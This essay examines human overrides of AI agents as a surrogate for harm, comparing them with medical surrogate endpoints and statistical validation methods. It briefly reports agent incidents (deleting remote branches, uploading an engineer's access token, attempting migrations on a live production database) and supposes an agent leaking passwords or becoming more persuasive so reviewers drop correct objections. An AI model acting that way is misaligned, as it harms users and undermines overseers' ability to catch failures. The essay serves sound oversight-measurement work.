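# Human overrides and interventions as surrogate measures of AI agent failure

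## What is counted and what it is meant to stand for

An AI agent takes actions, such as editing files, driving a car or renewing a prescription, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Organisations that run agents usually have people who can stop them. Many count how often these people do so and treat the count as a measure of safety, reasoning that a safe agent seldom needs stopping.

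Suppose a company runs a coding agent for its engineers. Over 10,000 sessions in March, the engineers block or reverse 2,000 of the agent's actions. The company then installs a new release, and the engineers block or reverse 1,000 actions over 10,000 sessions in May. The company announces that overrides have fallen by half and that the agent is now twice as safe.

Interventions may fall because an agent has improved, but they would also fall if engineers stopped reading what they approve or moved the agent onto easier work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among the company's own staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users at large, newcomers interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch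 of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. If interruptions measured danger, the agent would become nearly twice as dangerous as its users got better at handling it. Anthropic's more believable explanation is that newcomers tend to approve each action beforehand and have little left to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

### Interventions, failures and harm

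Researchers still disagree about what an agent is, as Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents. Anthropic's working definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, is enough for counting interventions.

A failure is an action by the agent that would cause harm if nobody stopped it. The harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes per unit of use, such as an action, a session, a mile or a patient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of failures from the company's incident log. The agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database. If an engineer stops such a migration in time, it is still a failure but causes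 no harm. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) defines an "unsafe-action rate" that measures failures rather than harm. It is the share of all actions the agent executed or recommended that break safety limits or authorisation policy, so an unsafe recommendation counts even if nobody carries it out.

An intervention is any moment when a person steps into the agent's work. It is an override if the person starts it, by blocking, reversing or taking over an action, and an escalation if the agent or an automatic monitor starts it, by handing a decision to a person. A disengagement is the switching off of a vehicle's self-driving mode, and it can be either. A since-replaced version of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required manufacturers to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated each disengagement.

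In medicine, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that lets an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs used for chronic conditions. The table lists the terms with examples from the three fields.

| | Coding | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code | A car in self-driving mode | Doctronic's renewal system |
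| Failure | A command that would delete colleagues' work | Braking too late for a pedestrian | Renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient |
| Harm rate | Data losses per 1,000 sessions | Injuries per million miles | Serious drug reactions per 1,000 patients |
| Override | An engineer rejects the command | The test driver takes the wheel | A physician refuses a renewal that the system recommended |
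| Escalation | The agent stops and asks which files to delete | The car alerts the driver to take over | The system passes the case to a physician |
| Disengagement | No such term; the nearest thing is ending the session | Self-driving mode switches off, whoever started it | No such term; the nearest thing is suspending the system |

The Utah pilot also shows how much the intervention rate depends on which of these a company counts. TechTarget reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians also reviewed the recommendations and agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 9% they disagreed with amount to about 6.5% of all cases. Adding the escalations brings the figure to 34.5%. Because a physician looked at every case, a definition that includes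 routine review gives 100%. The sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but even with better data, whoever reports the intervention rate would still have to choose which percentage to use and state that choice.

Overrides do not match failures one to one. When Anthropic sorted a large sample of interruptions of Claude Code by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but a user who stops the agent because they already have enough help has not prevented anything.

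Failures can also disappear from the count without anyone fixing the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, and the agent tries another way. The software stops and escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The earlier blocks are neither overrides nor escalations, since no person took part. A company that turns on such a filter should therefore expect fewer overrides even if the agent attempts the same actions as before.

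### Choosing the denominator

Lassiter and Bent list two formulas for the human intervention rate, both from Xu's *AI Agent Systems* (2026). Say that an agent works on *N* tasks. Task *i* takes *T<sub>i</sub>* steps, during which people intervene *H<sub>i</sub>* times, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if they intervene at all and 0 if they do not. Then:

$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

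$$\text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

InterventionRate is the share of tasks with any intervention. InterventionsPerStep is the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Xu counts manual approvals as interventions, along with corrections and rollbacks, so a product that asks permission before every action will have an InterventionRate near 100% even if its users never refuse anything. It is better to report routine approvals separately.

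The two formulas can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. In this invented example, agent B takes four times as many steps per task as agent A:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Steps | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Tasks with at least one intervention | 20 | 30 |
| Total interventions | 20 | 40 |
| Share of tasks with any intervention | **20%** | 30% |
| Interventions per step | 2% | **1%** |

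A vendor selling A would quote the share of tasks, and a vendor selling B would quote interventions per step. Neither would be lying.

The share of tasks with at least one intervention can rise with task length even if the agent behaves the same at each step. If people intervene at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, that share is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> for tasks of *T* steps. When *p* is 1%, it is 9.6% for ten-step tasks and 33% for forty-step tasks, so a company that moved its agent from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would see the share more than triple. The number of interventions per step, by contrast, can fall because the agent splits the same work into more steps. If an update makes the agent issue four small commands where it used to issue one large one, and people intervene as often per task as before, the rate falls by three quarters.

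Some measures use other denominators. Car makers, for example, divide by miles driven. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, defines its human intervention rate as the share of all steps that humans take. This measures how much of the work people did, so one long takeover counts for more than several quick vetoes. *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses the term "user intervention rate" for a count of corrections, rollbacks and other user interventions within a task, with no denominator.

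The override rate should use the same unit as the harm rate it stands for. If the company in the opening example worries about data losses per session, it should count overrides per session and check that sessions in May were about as long as sessions in March. It should also publish the raw totals of interventions, tasks, steps and sessions, which takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate the other rates.

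### Why overrides stand in for harm

Overrides serve as a surrogate measure because harm is hard to count. One reason is that severe harm is rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API (the interface that lets customers' software use its models) appeared irreversible, and most irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, do no damage. When its engineers tested the auto-mode classifier, they had 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions but only 52 real dangerous ones.

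Severe harm is so rare that using it to compare releases is very slow. Suppose it occurs once in 100,000 sessions and a new release halves it. The company would need about 4.7 million sessions under each release to detect the improvement, by a standard sample-size calculation (independent events, 5% significance, 80% power). If overrides occur once in ten sessions and also halve, about 470 sessions under each release are enough, which a mid-sized firm might collect in a week.

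Harm can also appear late. Xu notes that coding agents' failures may be subtle and delayed. For example, a change may weaken security without anyone noticing until the software runs under production-like conditions. Much harm probably goes unreported too. An engineer who restores a deleted branch from a backup may never mention it, and a patient who feels ill may not connect the illness with an automatic renewal.

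Overrides, by contrast, are plentiful and already recorded. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, leaving about 7% that they don't. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software can log each decision with the time, the tool, whether the answer was "accept" or "reject", and whether it came from a person or a setting, so a manager can get the override count the same day.

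In medicine, which has had the same problem for decades, the target outcome is the outcome that matters in itself. A surrogate is a measure that researchers use in its place because it is quicker, cheaper or more frequent. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kidney disease. Patients and doctors care about kidney failure, but it may come only after ten or twenty years, so trials measure how fast the kidneys lose their capacity to filter blood. For an AI agent, the harm rate is the target outcome, and the override count is a proposed surrogate for it.

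US law recognises two grades of surrogate, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A measure "known to predict clinical benefit", such as blood pressure for hypertension drugs, can support traditional approval. A measure only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", such as the reduction of amyloid plaques in the brain for Alzheimer's drugs, can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious conditions. According to an FDA explainer, a surrogate needs extensive evidence to reach the higher grade, usually including clinical trials. A glossary that the FDA wrote with the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, adds a lower grade, the "candidate" surrogate. An override count that nobody has compared with harm is a candidate at best. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues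 (2026) recall in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* that regulators have been wrong about better-studied measures.

Unlike a blood pressure reading, which doesn't affect the patient's heart, an override prevents the harm it is used as evidence of. A high override count can therefore come from a bad agent, good supervisors, or both.

### Four uses of one number

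How good a surrogate has to be depends on the decision based on it. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, considering the disease, the patients, how the drug works and the treatments already available. It warns that a surrogate accepted in one setting may not work in another. Override counts also need to be judged case by case, because people use them in at least four ways.

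The least demanding use of override counts is as an alarm, which only requires that jumps in the count accompany real trouble reasonably often. If overrides triple the day after a release, somebody should look into it, and if the cause is a confusing new menu, the company has lost a few hours. But a month with few overrides is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since people may have missed the failures.

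Using override rates to compare two releases of an agent requires keeping the supervision and the work the same. The cleanest way to do this is to run both versions side by side and split sessions between them. *Wink* (2026) did something close to this for a system that detects when a coding agent is going astray and steers it back. Sessions with the system had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers than sessions without it (p = 0.014). *Wink* presents this as a reduction in the human oversight that the agent needs, and the comparison supports that claim. Calling the agent safer would require further evidence that changes that lower overrides also tend to lower harm. Calling an agent "twice as safe" because it has half as many overrides would also assume that harm falls in proportion.

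A hospital or an insurer wants an absolute harm rate, such as the number of serious errors per 10,000 patients. Calculating that rate from overrides requires knowing how many overrides were necessary, how many failures the reviewers let through, and how often those failures did damage. None of this is in the log. Medicine has a similar divide. Taylor and colleagues report that the agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug have been warier of surrogates than the regulators who license it. These agencies may need to estimate the size of the benefit to judge whether the drug is worth its price.

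Comparing companies is even harder. Two firms' agents do different work under different reviewers, and each firm has its own logging rules and its own reasons to prefer a low number. The Utah figures ranged from 6.5% to 100% for one system in one pilot, so two firms running identical systems could publish very different rates without either making a mistake. A fair comparison would need a shared definition and denominator, plus separate evidence from each firm about what its reviewers miss. Even a legal definition may not be enough. California had one for disengagements, but its DMV still complained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) that companies were "overreporting" routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

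## Medical surrogates that misled regulators

Cardiologists in the 1980s had good reasons to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Sudden death usually comes from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, so doctors suspected that the extra beats triggered it. A portable recorder could count a day's extra beats, while a trial that measured deaths would need thousands of patients. Several drugs nearly eliminated the extra beats, and the FDA approved two of them, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986. Chen and colleagues list both among the drugs approved on the basis of a surrogate that people had only assumed would predict patient outcomes.

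The case for counting overrides combines convenience and plausibility in much the same way.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Nobody had shown that removing the extra beats prevented deaths. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, lowered mortality after heart attacks, but according to a US government summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it was unclear whether they did so by calming the rhythm. A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. Its results led researchers to start the full trial, CAST, in 1987, which tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

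The trial admitted patients who had at least six extra beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more, and few or no symptoms. Their hearts also had to pump out no more than 55% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, or no more than 40% if the heart attack was at least 90 days old. All patients first took the drugs openly, with both they and their doctors knowing which drug it was, while the doctors looked for one that worked. Patients continued to the main trial only if they tolerated a drug and it removed at least 80% of their extra beats and 90% of their runs of rapid beats. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had qualified. The researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

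Before randomisation, CAST excluded patients whose abnormal beats the drugs had failed to suppress. This gave the surrogate its best chance to predict benefit, because the drugs' defenders could not blame a bad result on those patients, as they could have in an ordinary trial.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms after an average of ten months. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 33 of the 730 patients on these drugs (4.5%) had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo (1.2%). The risk was 3.6 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). Deaths from all causes totaled 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The trial of moricizine continued as CAST II, which the researchers also stopped early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

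The final count for encainide and flecainide, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, was 63 deaths among 755 patients against 26 among 743. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks the deaths down by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
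| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in the two groups, so these milder events did not reveal the danger. Individual deaths would not have alarmed many doctors either, because they already expected some heart attack survivors to die suddenly. The harm became visible only in comparison with a placebo group. A company that checks its override count only against minor incidents could miss severe harm in the same way.

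Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but still does harm. The researchers could not say how the drugs had killed people.

### Blood sugar and rosiglitazone

The FDA approved rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes in 1999 because it lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. HbA1c is a much better surrogate than extra heartbeats. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva et al., 2025) cites it as a reproducible, standardised measure that the FDA accepts in trials of diabetes drugs. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But many people with diabetes die of heart disease, and a drug can affect the heart in ways largely unrelated to blood sugar.

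In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone and found 86 heart attacks among patients taking it and 72 in the comparison groups. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). In September 2010, eleven years after approving it, the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines. The European regulator suspended sales.

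The evidence then moved back in the drug's favour. The RECORD trial had followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Cardiovascular disease had led to hospitalisation or death in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on other diabetes drugs, although heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone. Critics distrusted how the trial had classified these events, but outside experts re-examined its records and reached much the same result, and in November 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. Rosiglitazone does increase the risk of heart failure, but an increased risk of heart attack remains unproven.

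HbA1c could not show whether a diabetes drug raised cardiovascular risk. In 2008 the FDA kept HbA1c as the basis for approving diabetes drugs, but began asking manufacturers for separate evidence that each new drug did not raise that risk unacceptably. An organisation could likewise keep override counts for routine use and check directly for the harms they would miss.

### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

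Rosiglitazone received traditional approval, while bevacizumab and Makena received accelerated approval, which the FDA created by regulation in 1992 and Congress wrote into law in 1997. The FDA described the requirements for accelerated approval in its 2022 briefing on Makena. The drug must generally offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Its maker must prove the effect on the surrogate to the same standard as for any other drug, so the FDA accepts less certainty only about whether that effect predicts a benefit to patients. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial, and if that trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual.

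Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In February 2008 the FDA approved it for metastatic breast cancer based on progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, the approval relied on one study, E2100, in which the drug added 5.5 months to median progression-free survival. The study did not show that women lived longer or felt better.

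Two confirmatory trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, were already under way, and the FDA received their results in November 2009. In one part of RIBBON1, the gain in progression-free survival was 2.9 months, about half the gain in E2100, and the FDA concluded that neither trial confirmed the size of the earlier effect. The FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) also states that the drug did not prolong women's lives. In July 2010 the agency's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 against using the drug for breast cancer. The FDA proposed withdrawing that approval in December, and the manufacturer, Genentech, demanded a hearing. The oncology news site ecancer reported that advisers at the June 2011 hearing voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal. The commissioner revoked the breast cancer approval in November 2011, three years and nine months after the FDA granted it and two years after the agency received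 the trial results. Bevacizumab remains on sale for other cancers.

Both confirmatory trials used progression-free survival as their main measure. If they had matched the 5.5 months, the FDA might have treated the approval as confirmed even though nobody had shown that the women lived longer. A company could make the same mistake if it tried to confirm its override count against the number of alerts from an automatic monitor, because that number is also a surrogate.

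### Makena and preterm birth

Makena, a synthetic hormone given by weekly injection, was meant to protect babies by preventing early birth. Its surrogate was delivery before 37 weeks of pregnancy, according to the FDA's documents. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives it as progesterone levels. The FDA calls early delivery an "intermediate clinical endpoint" rather than a surrogate, but it works like one under the accelerated approval rules.

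In 2006 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for preventing death and illness in newborns. They voted 13 to 8 that preventing births before 35 weeks was adequate, and 20 to 1 that preventing births before 32 weeks was. Very premature babies face far greater dangers than those born a week or two early, and Makena's effect was clearest in births between 35 and 37 weeks. The FDA later accepted the 37-week surrogate after new research showed that even babies born slightly early had more problems than babies born at term. It approved Makena in February 2011.

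The approval relied on Trial 002, which ran from 1999 to 2002. The confirmatory study, Trial 003, ran from 2009 to 2018 and was almost four times as large:

| | Trial 002: Makena | Trial 002: placebo | Trial 003: Makena | Trial 003: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 310 | 153 | 1,130 | 578 |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
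| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The newborn figures for Trial 002 come from an analysis the FDA requested afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. In Trial 003, the drug had no detectable effect on newborns or the timing of birth.

Covis, which owned Makena by the end, argued that Trial 003 had enrolled women at lower risk, and the placebo rates support that. But the FDA looked for a group of women who benefited in both trials and found none. It also pointed out that 55% of the placebo group in Trial 002 gave birth early, strikingly more than the roughly 37% researchers had expected, and that a single university had supplied 27% of the women. The FDA thought the original result could have been a false positive.

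Approving Makena made it harder to test whether the drug worked. Once American women could get it from their doctors, few wanted to risk a placebo, so the researchers recruited three in five participants in Russia and Ukraine. Similarly, a company that dismisses its reviewers because overrides of its AI agents have fallen loses the people who could have checked whether the agents were failing less often.

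Withdrawal was slow even after the trial had failed. The manufacturer announced the results in March 2019, and that October all 16 voting advisers agreed that the trial had not verified a benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. At the hearing two years later, a new panel reached the same conclusion by 15 votes to 0 (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). Covis agreed that the trial had not verified a benefit to newborns but still wanted to keep the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions in April 2023, twelve years after approval. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug it had approved on promising early data off the market. Other manufacturers had given in once the FDA made its intention clear.

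### The dispute over amyloid

Alzheimer's specialists still disagree about whether the reduction of amyloid plaques is a good surrogate. Genetics offers some support, since some families carry mutations that lead to a build-up of amyloid and to inherited forms of the disease. Drug trials also partly fit the pattern expected of a good surrogate. Early antibodies that hardly changed the plaques did not slow patients' decline, while two later ones, lecanemab and donanemab, removed much more amyloid and did slow it. The FDA gave them traditional approval in 2023 and 2024, based on trials that measured memory and daily functioning. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Biogen, which sells lecanemab with Eisai, conclude that the evidence supports the surrogate.

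Gantenerumab also reduced plaques, but it failed in two large trials in 2022. Chen and colleagues count this as support for the surrogate too, because the small clinical effect fits the amount of amyloid the drug removed. That argument is fair if the relation between plaques and decline is fixed in advance, but if researchers revise it after each trial, hardly any result could count against the surrogate. Aducanumab is harder to defend. The FDA approved it in 2021 for its effect on plaques, and Biogen later took it off the market without confirming that it helped patients.

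Critics also doubt that the benefit is worth having. Wang and colleagues write that the drugs probably have a limited ability to prevent cognitive decline, and that they carry serious risks of brain swelling and bleeding. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for patients on placebo. Some neurologists think that patients and families would not notice this 0.45-point difference, while others value any delay.

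Both sides may be partly right. Amyloid removal could reliably predict slower decline, but the slowing could be too small to matter much, and an amyloid scan does not indicate the risk of bleeding. Similarly, a fall in overrides may correctly indicate the direction of a change in harm but provide little information about its size.

### How often later trials confirm a benefit

Makena and bevacizumab are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often surrogates mislead. The many approvals of cancer drugs give a better idea. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) covers 392 US approvals from 2006 to early 2023, both accelerated and traditional. Researchers later tested survival for 147 of the approvals based on a surrogate, and found that the drug extended life in 38 of them, about a quarter. Another 130 approvals had never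 had such a test.

Some of the other 109 drugs may still extend survival. A trial can miss this benefit if it is too small, or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, as they often do. But the method favored the drugs in one respect, because it counted a drug as a success after one positive trial even if others were negative.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. By then the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to traditional approval, but only 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The gap arises because the FDA sometimes accepts one surrogate as confirmation of another. A drug approved because it shrinks tumours can pass its confirmatory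 test by delaying their growth, as Elbaz and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues report that trials after approval found the drug ineffective in about a quarter of the accelerated cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020.

Congress tightened the rules in a December 2022 spending law. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report their progress about every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is simpler. Witten notes that the new procedure did not apply to withdrawals already in progress, so it came too late for Makena. Starting a trial early also does not guarantee a quick answer. Trial 003 took nine years, even though it began two years before Makena's approval and most of its American participants joined before the drug went on sale.

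An organisation that wants to rely on override counts should follow the timing of this reform and start measuring harm directly before it relaxes supervision, while it still has reviewers and a reason to keep them.

### Why the surrogates failed

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) traced the causal paths between the treatment, the surrogate and the target outcome to explain why surrogates fail.

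A surrogate may predict an outcome only because both have a common cause, in which case changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. HDL, or "good" cholesterol, may be an example. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, but Ayupova and colleagues note that raising it with treatment has not consistently prevented heart attacks. Similarly, engineers might reject a coding agent's work for bad formatting most often on the same neglected projects where data losses occur. An update that fixed the formatting would then reduce overrides without reducing data losses.

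Sometimes the surrogate does lie on a causal path to the outcome, but the disease also acts through other paths that the treatment does not affect. Bevacizumab is probably an example, since it delayed tumour growth on scans but did not change whatever else determined how long the women lived. Similarly, an override count includes only the failures that reviewers can recognise, so a release that removes obvious errors and keeps subtle ones will look safer than it is.

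A treatment can also have effects that bypass the surrogate. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but caused heart failure. The drugs in CAST must also have had such an effect. If the extra beats had been irrelevant, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged, but the drugs more than doubled it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) points out that trials that rely on surrogates tend to be small and short, which makes them poorly suited to finding such harms. An update that makes an AI agent's explanations more persuasive could reduce overrides by leading reviewers to drop correct objections.

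Fleming and DeMets also describe the opposite error, in which a treatment helps in a way the surrogate does not measure. Suppose an agent has been leaking passwords without any reviewer noticing. An update that stops the leaks will reduce harm but leave the override count unchanged.

Makena does not fit any of these categories well. In the larger trial the drug did not change the surrogate, so the trial could not show whether postponing births would have helped the babies. The mistake was trusting one unusual study. The equivalent mistake with agents is trusting a single before-and-after comparison of overrides, when the month before the update may have been unusually bad.

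The FDA has raised the possibility that some preterm labour is a response to toxic conditions in the womb, in which case a drug that delayed it could leave the baby worse off. Nobody has established that this happens. But overrides do protect against harm, so a company that discourages its staff from stopping the agent will lower its override count by making the agent more dangerous.

### Viral load in HIV

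The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was a disappointing surrogate, although another surrogate from HIV research proved reliable. In the 1990s, the Concorde trial gave the drug zidovudine to 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

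Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was a much better surrogate. Ayupova and colleagues cite its reduction as a reliable predictor of slower disease and a lower risk of AIDS. Its mechanism was plausible because HIV causes the disease, but the extra heartbeats had also had a plausible mechanism. Unlike the heartbeats, viral load was supported by evidence about treatment. In the late 1990s, researchers from companies, universities and government pooled data from trials of several drugs. They found that patients whose viral load fell further on treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die, and that this held across different drug combinations, earlier treatments and starting viral loads.

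Randomised comparisons also linked greater suppression of HIV to better outcomes. In one 1997 trial, all the patients took two older drugs and half also took indinavir, which suppressed the virus much further. Of those who took indinavir, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The FDA later accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for traditional approval.

CAST's researchers started with evidence that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often. The HIV researchers could also show, for more than one drug, that fewer patients fell ill when treatment lowered the viral load. For override counts, the equivalent would be a record of how overrides and harm changed with each of many releases of an agent.

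## Statistical tests for a surrogate

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a surrogate. Most later methods began as attempts to fix problems with it. His definition and the later methods all relate three quantities: the treatment *Z* (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), the surrogate *S* and the target outcome *T*.

### Prentice's criteria

Under Prentice's definition, *S* is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects *S* is also a valid test of whether it affects *T*:

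$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Here *f*(*S* | *Z*) is the distribution of the surrogate among patients on a given treatment, and *f*(*S*) is its distribution among all patients. In plain terms, the drug changes the surrogate if and only if it changes the outcome.

The definition ties a surrogate to a particular treatment, as Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) point out in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. For example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but increased heart failure. Jardiance, another diabetes drug, also won approval by lowering blood sugar, but two years later it turned out to reduce cardiovascular deaths, as Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) recall in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Similarly, evidence that overrides track harm when a developer retrains its model gives little reason to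 expect that they will when the developer changes the permission settings.

Checking the definition directly would take many experiments, so Prentice proposed criteria that researchers could check in a trial:

- The treatment changes the surrogate: *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*).
- The treatment changes the target outcome: *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
- The surrogate predicts the target outcome: *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
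- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment: *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*).

The capture criterion is the hardest to meet. It requires that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing which treatment the patient took does not improve the forecast of the patient's outcome.

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the criteria to a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The target outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and the proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

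| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 103 | 87 |
| Early loss (surrogate) | 38 (37%) | 47 (54%) |
| Loss at one year (target outcome) | 39 (38%) | 47 (54%) |
| Loss at one year among patients without early loss | 9 of 65 (13.8%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Loss at one year among patients with early loss | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 38 of 47 (80.9%) |

Interferon made patients' sight significantly worse on both the surrogate (p = 0.018) and the target outcome (p = 0.026). Early loss also predicted later loss very strongly. The capture criterion requires no difference between the groups in the last two rows. The difference there was small and not significant (p = 0.34), so the surrogate appears to pass.

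But a nonsignificant result only means that the trial did not detect a remaining effect, and 190 patients are too few to rule one out. In a smaller trial, the surrogate would have been even more likely to pass. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) concludes that the criteria can only rule out poor surrogates, because validating a good one would require proving that an effect is exactly zero.

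Real surrogates seldom meet the criteria. The capture criterion fails if a drug affects the outcome through even one path that bypasses the surrogate, and most drugs probably have such a path. The criteria also require a significant effect on the target outcome, but researchers who have already shown that effect no longer need a surrogate. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) examined two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate. This surrogate was almost perfectly correlated with survival, but it failed the criteria because the treatment's effect on survival was not significant (p = 0.079).

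For surrogates with more than two values, the criteria are not equivalent to the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a data set of 1,000 patients in three surrogate categories, with risks of 20%, 50% and 80% whether or not the patient is treated. The treatment moves patients out of the middle category into both of the others, yet 280 of 500 patients have the bad outcome in each group. A new release of a coding agent could similarly change the pattern of overrides without changing the failure rate, by producing more sessions with no overrides and more sessions with many.

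### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992, Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no capture test with an estimate of how much of the effect the surrogate captures. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

where *β* is the treatment's effect on the target outcome, and *β<sub>S</sub>* is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If nothing remains, *PE* is 1.

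In the eye trial, *β* was 0.66 and *β<sub>S</sub>* was 0.36 (both on a log-odds scale), so the proportion explained was only 0.45, even though the surrogate had apparently passed Prentice's test. The estimate was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

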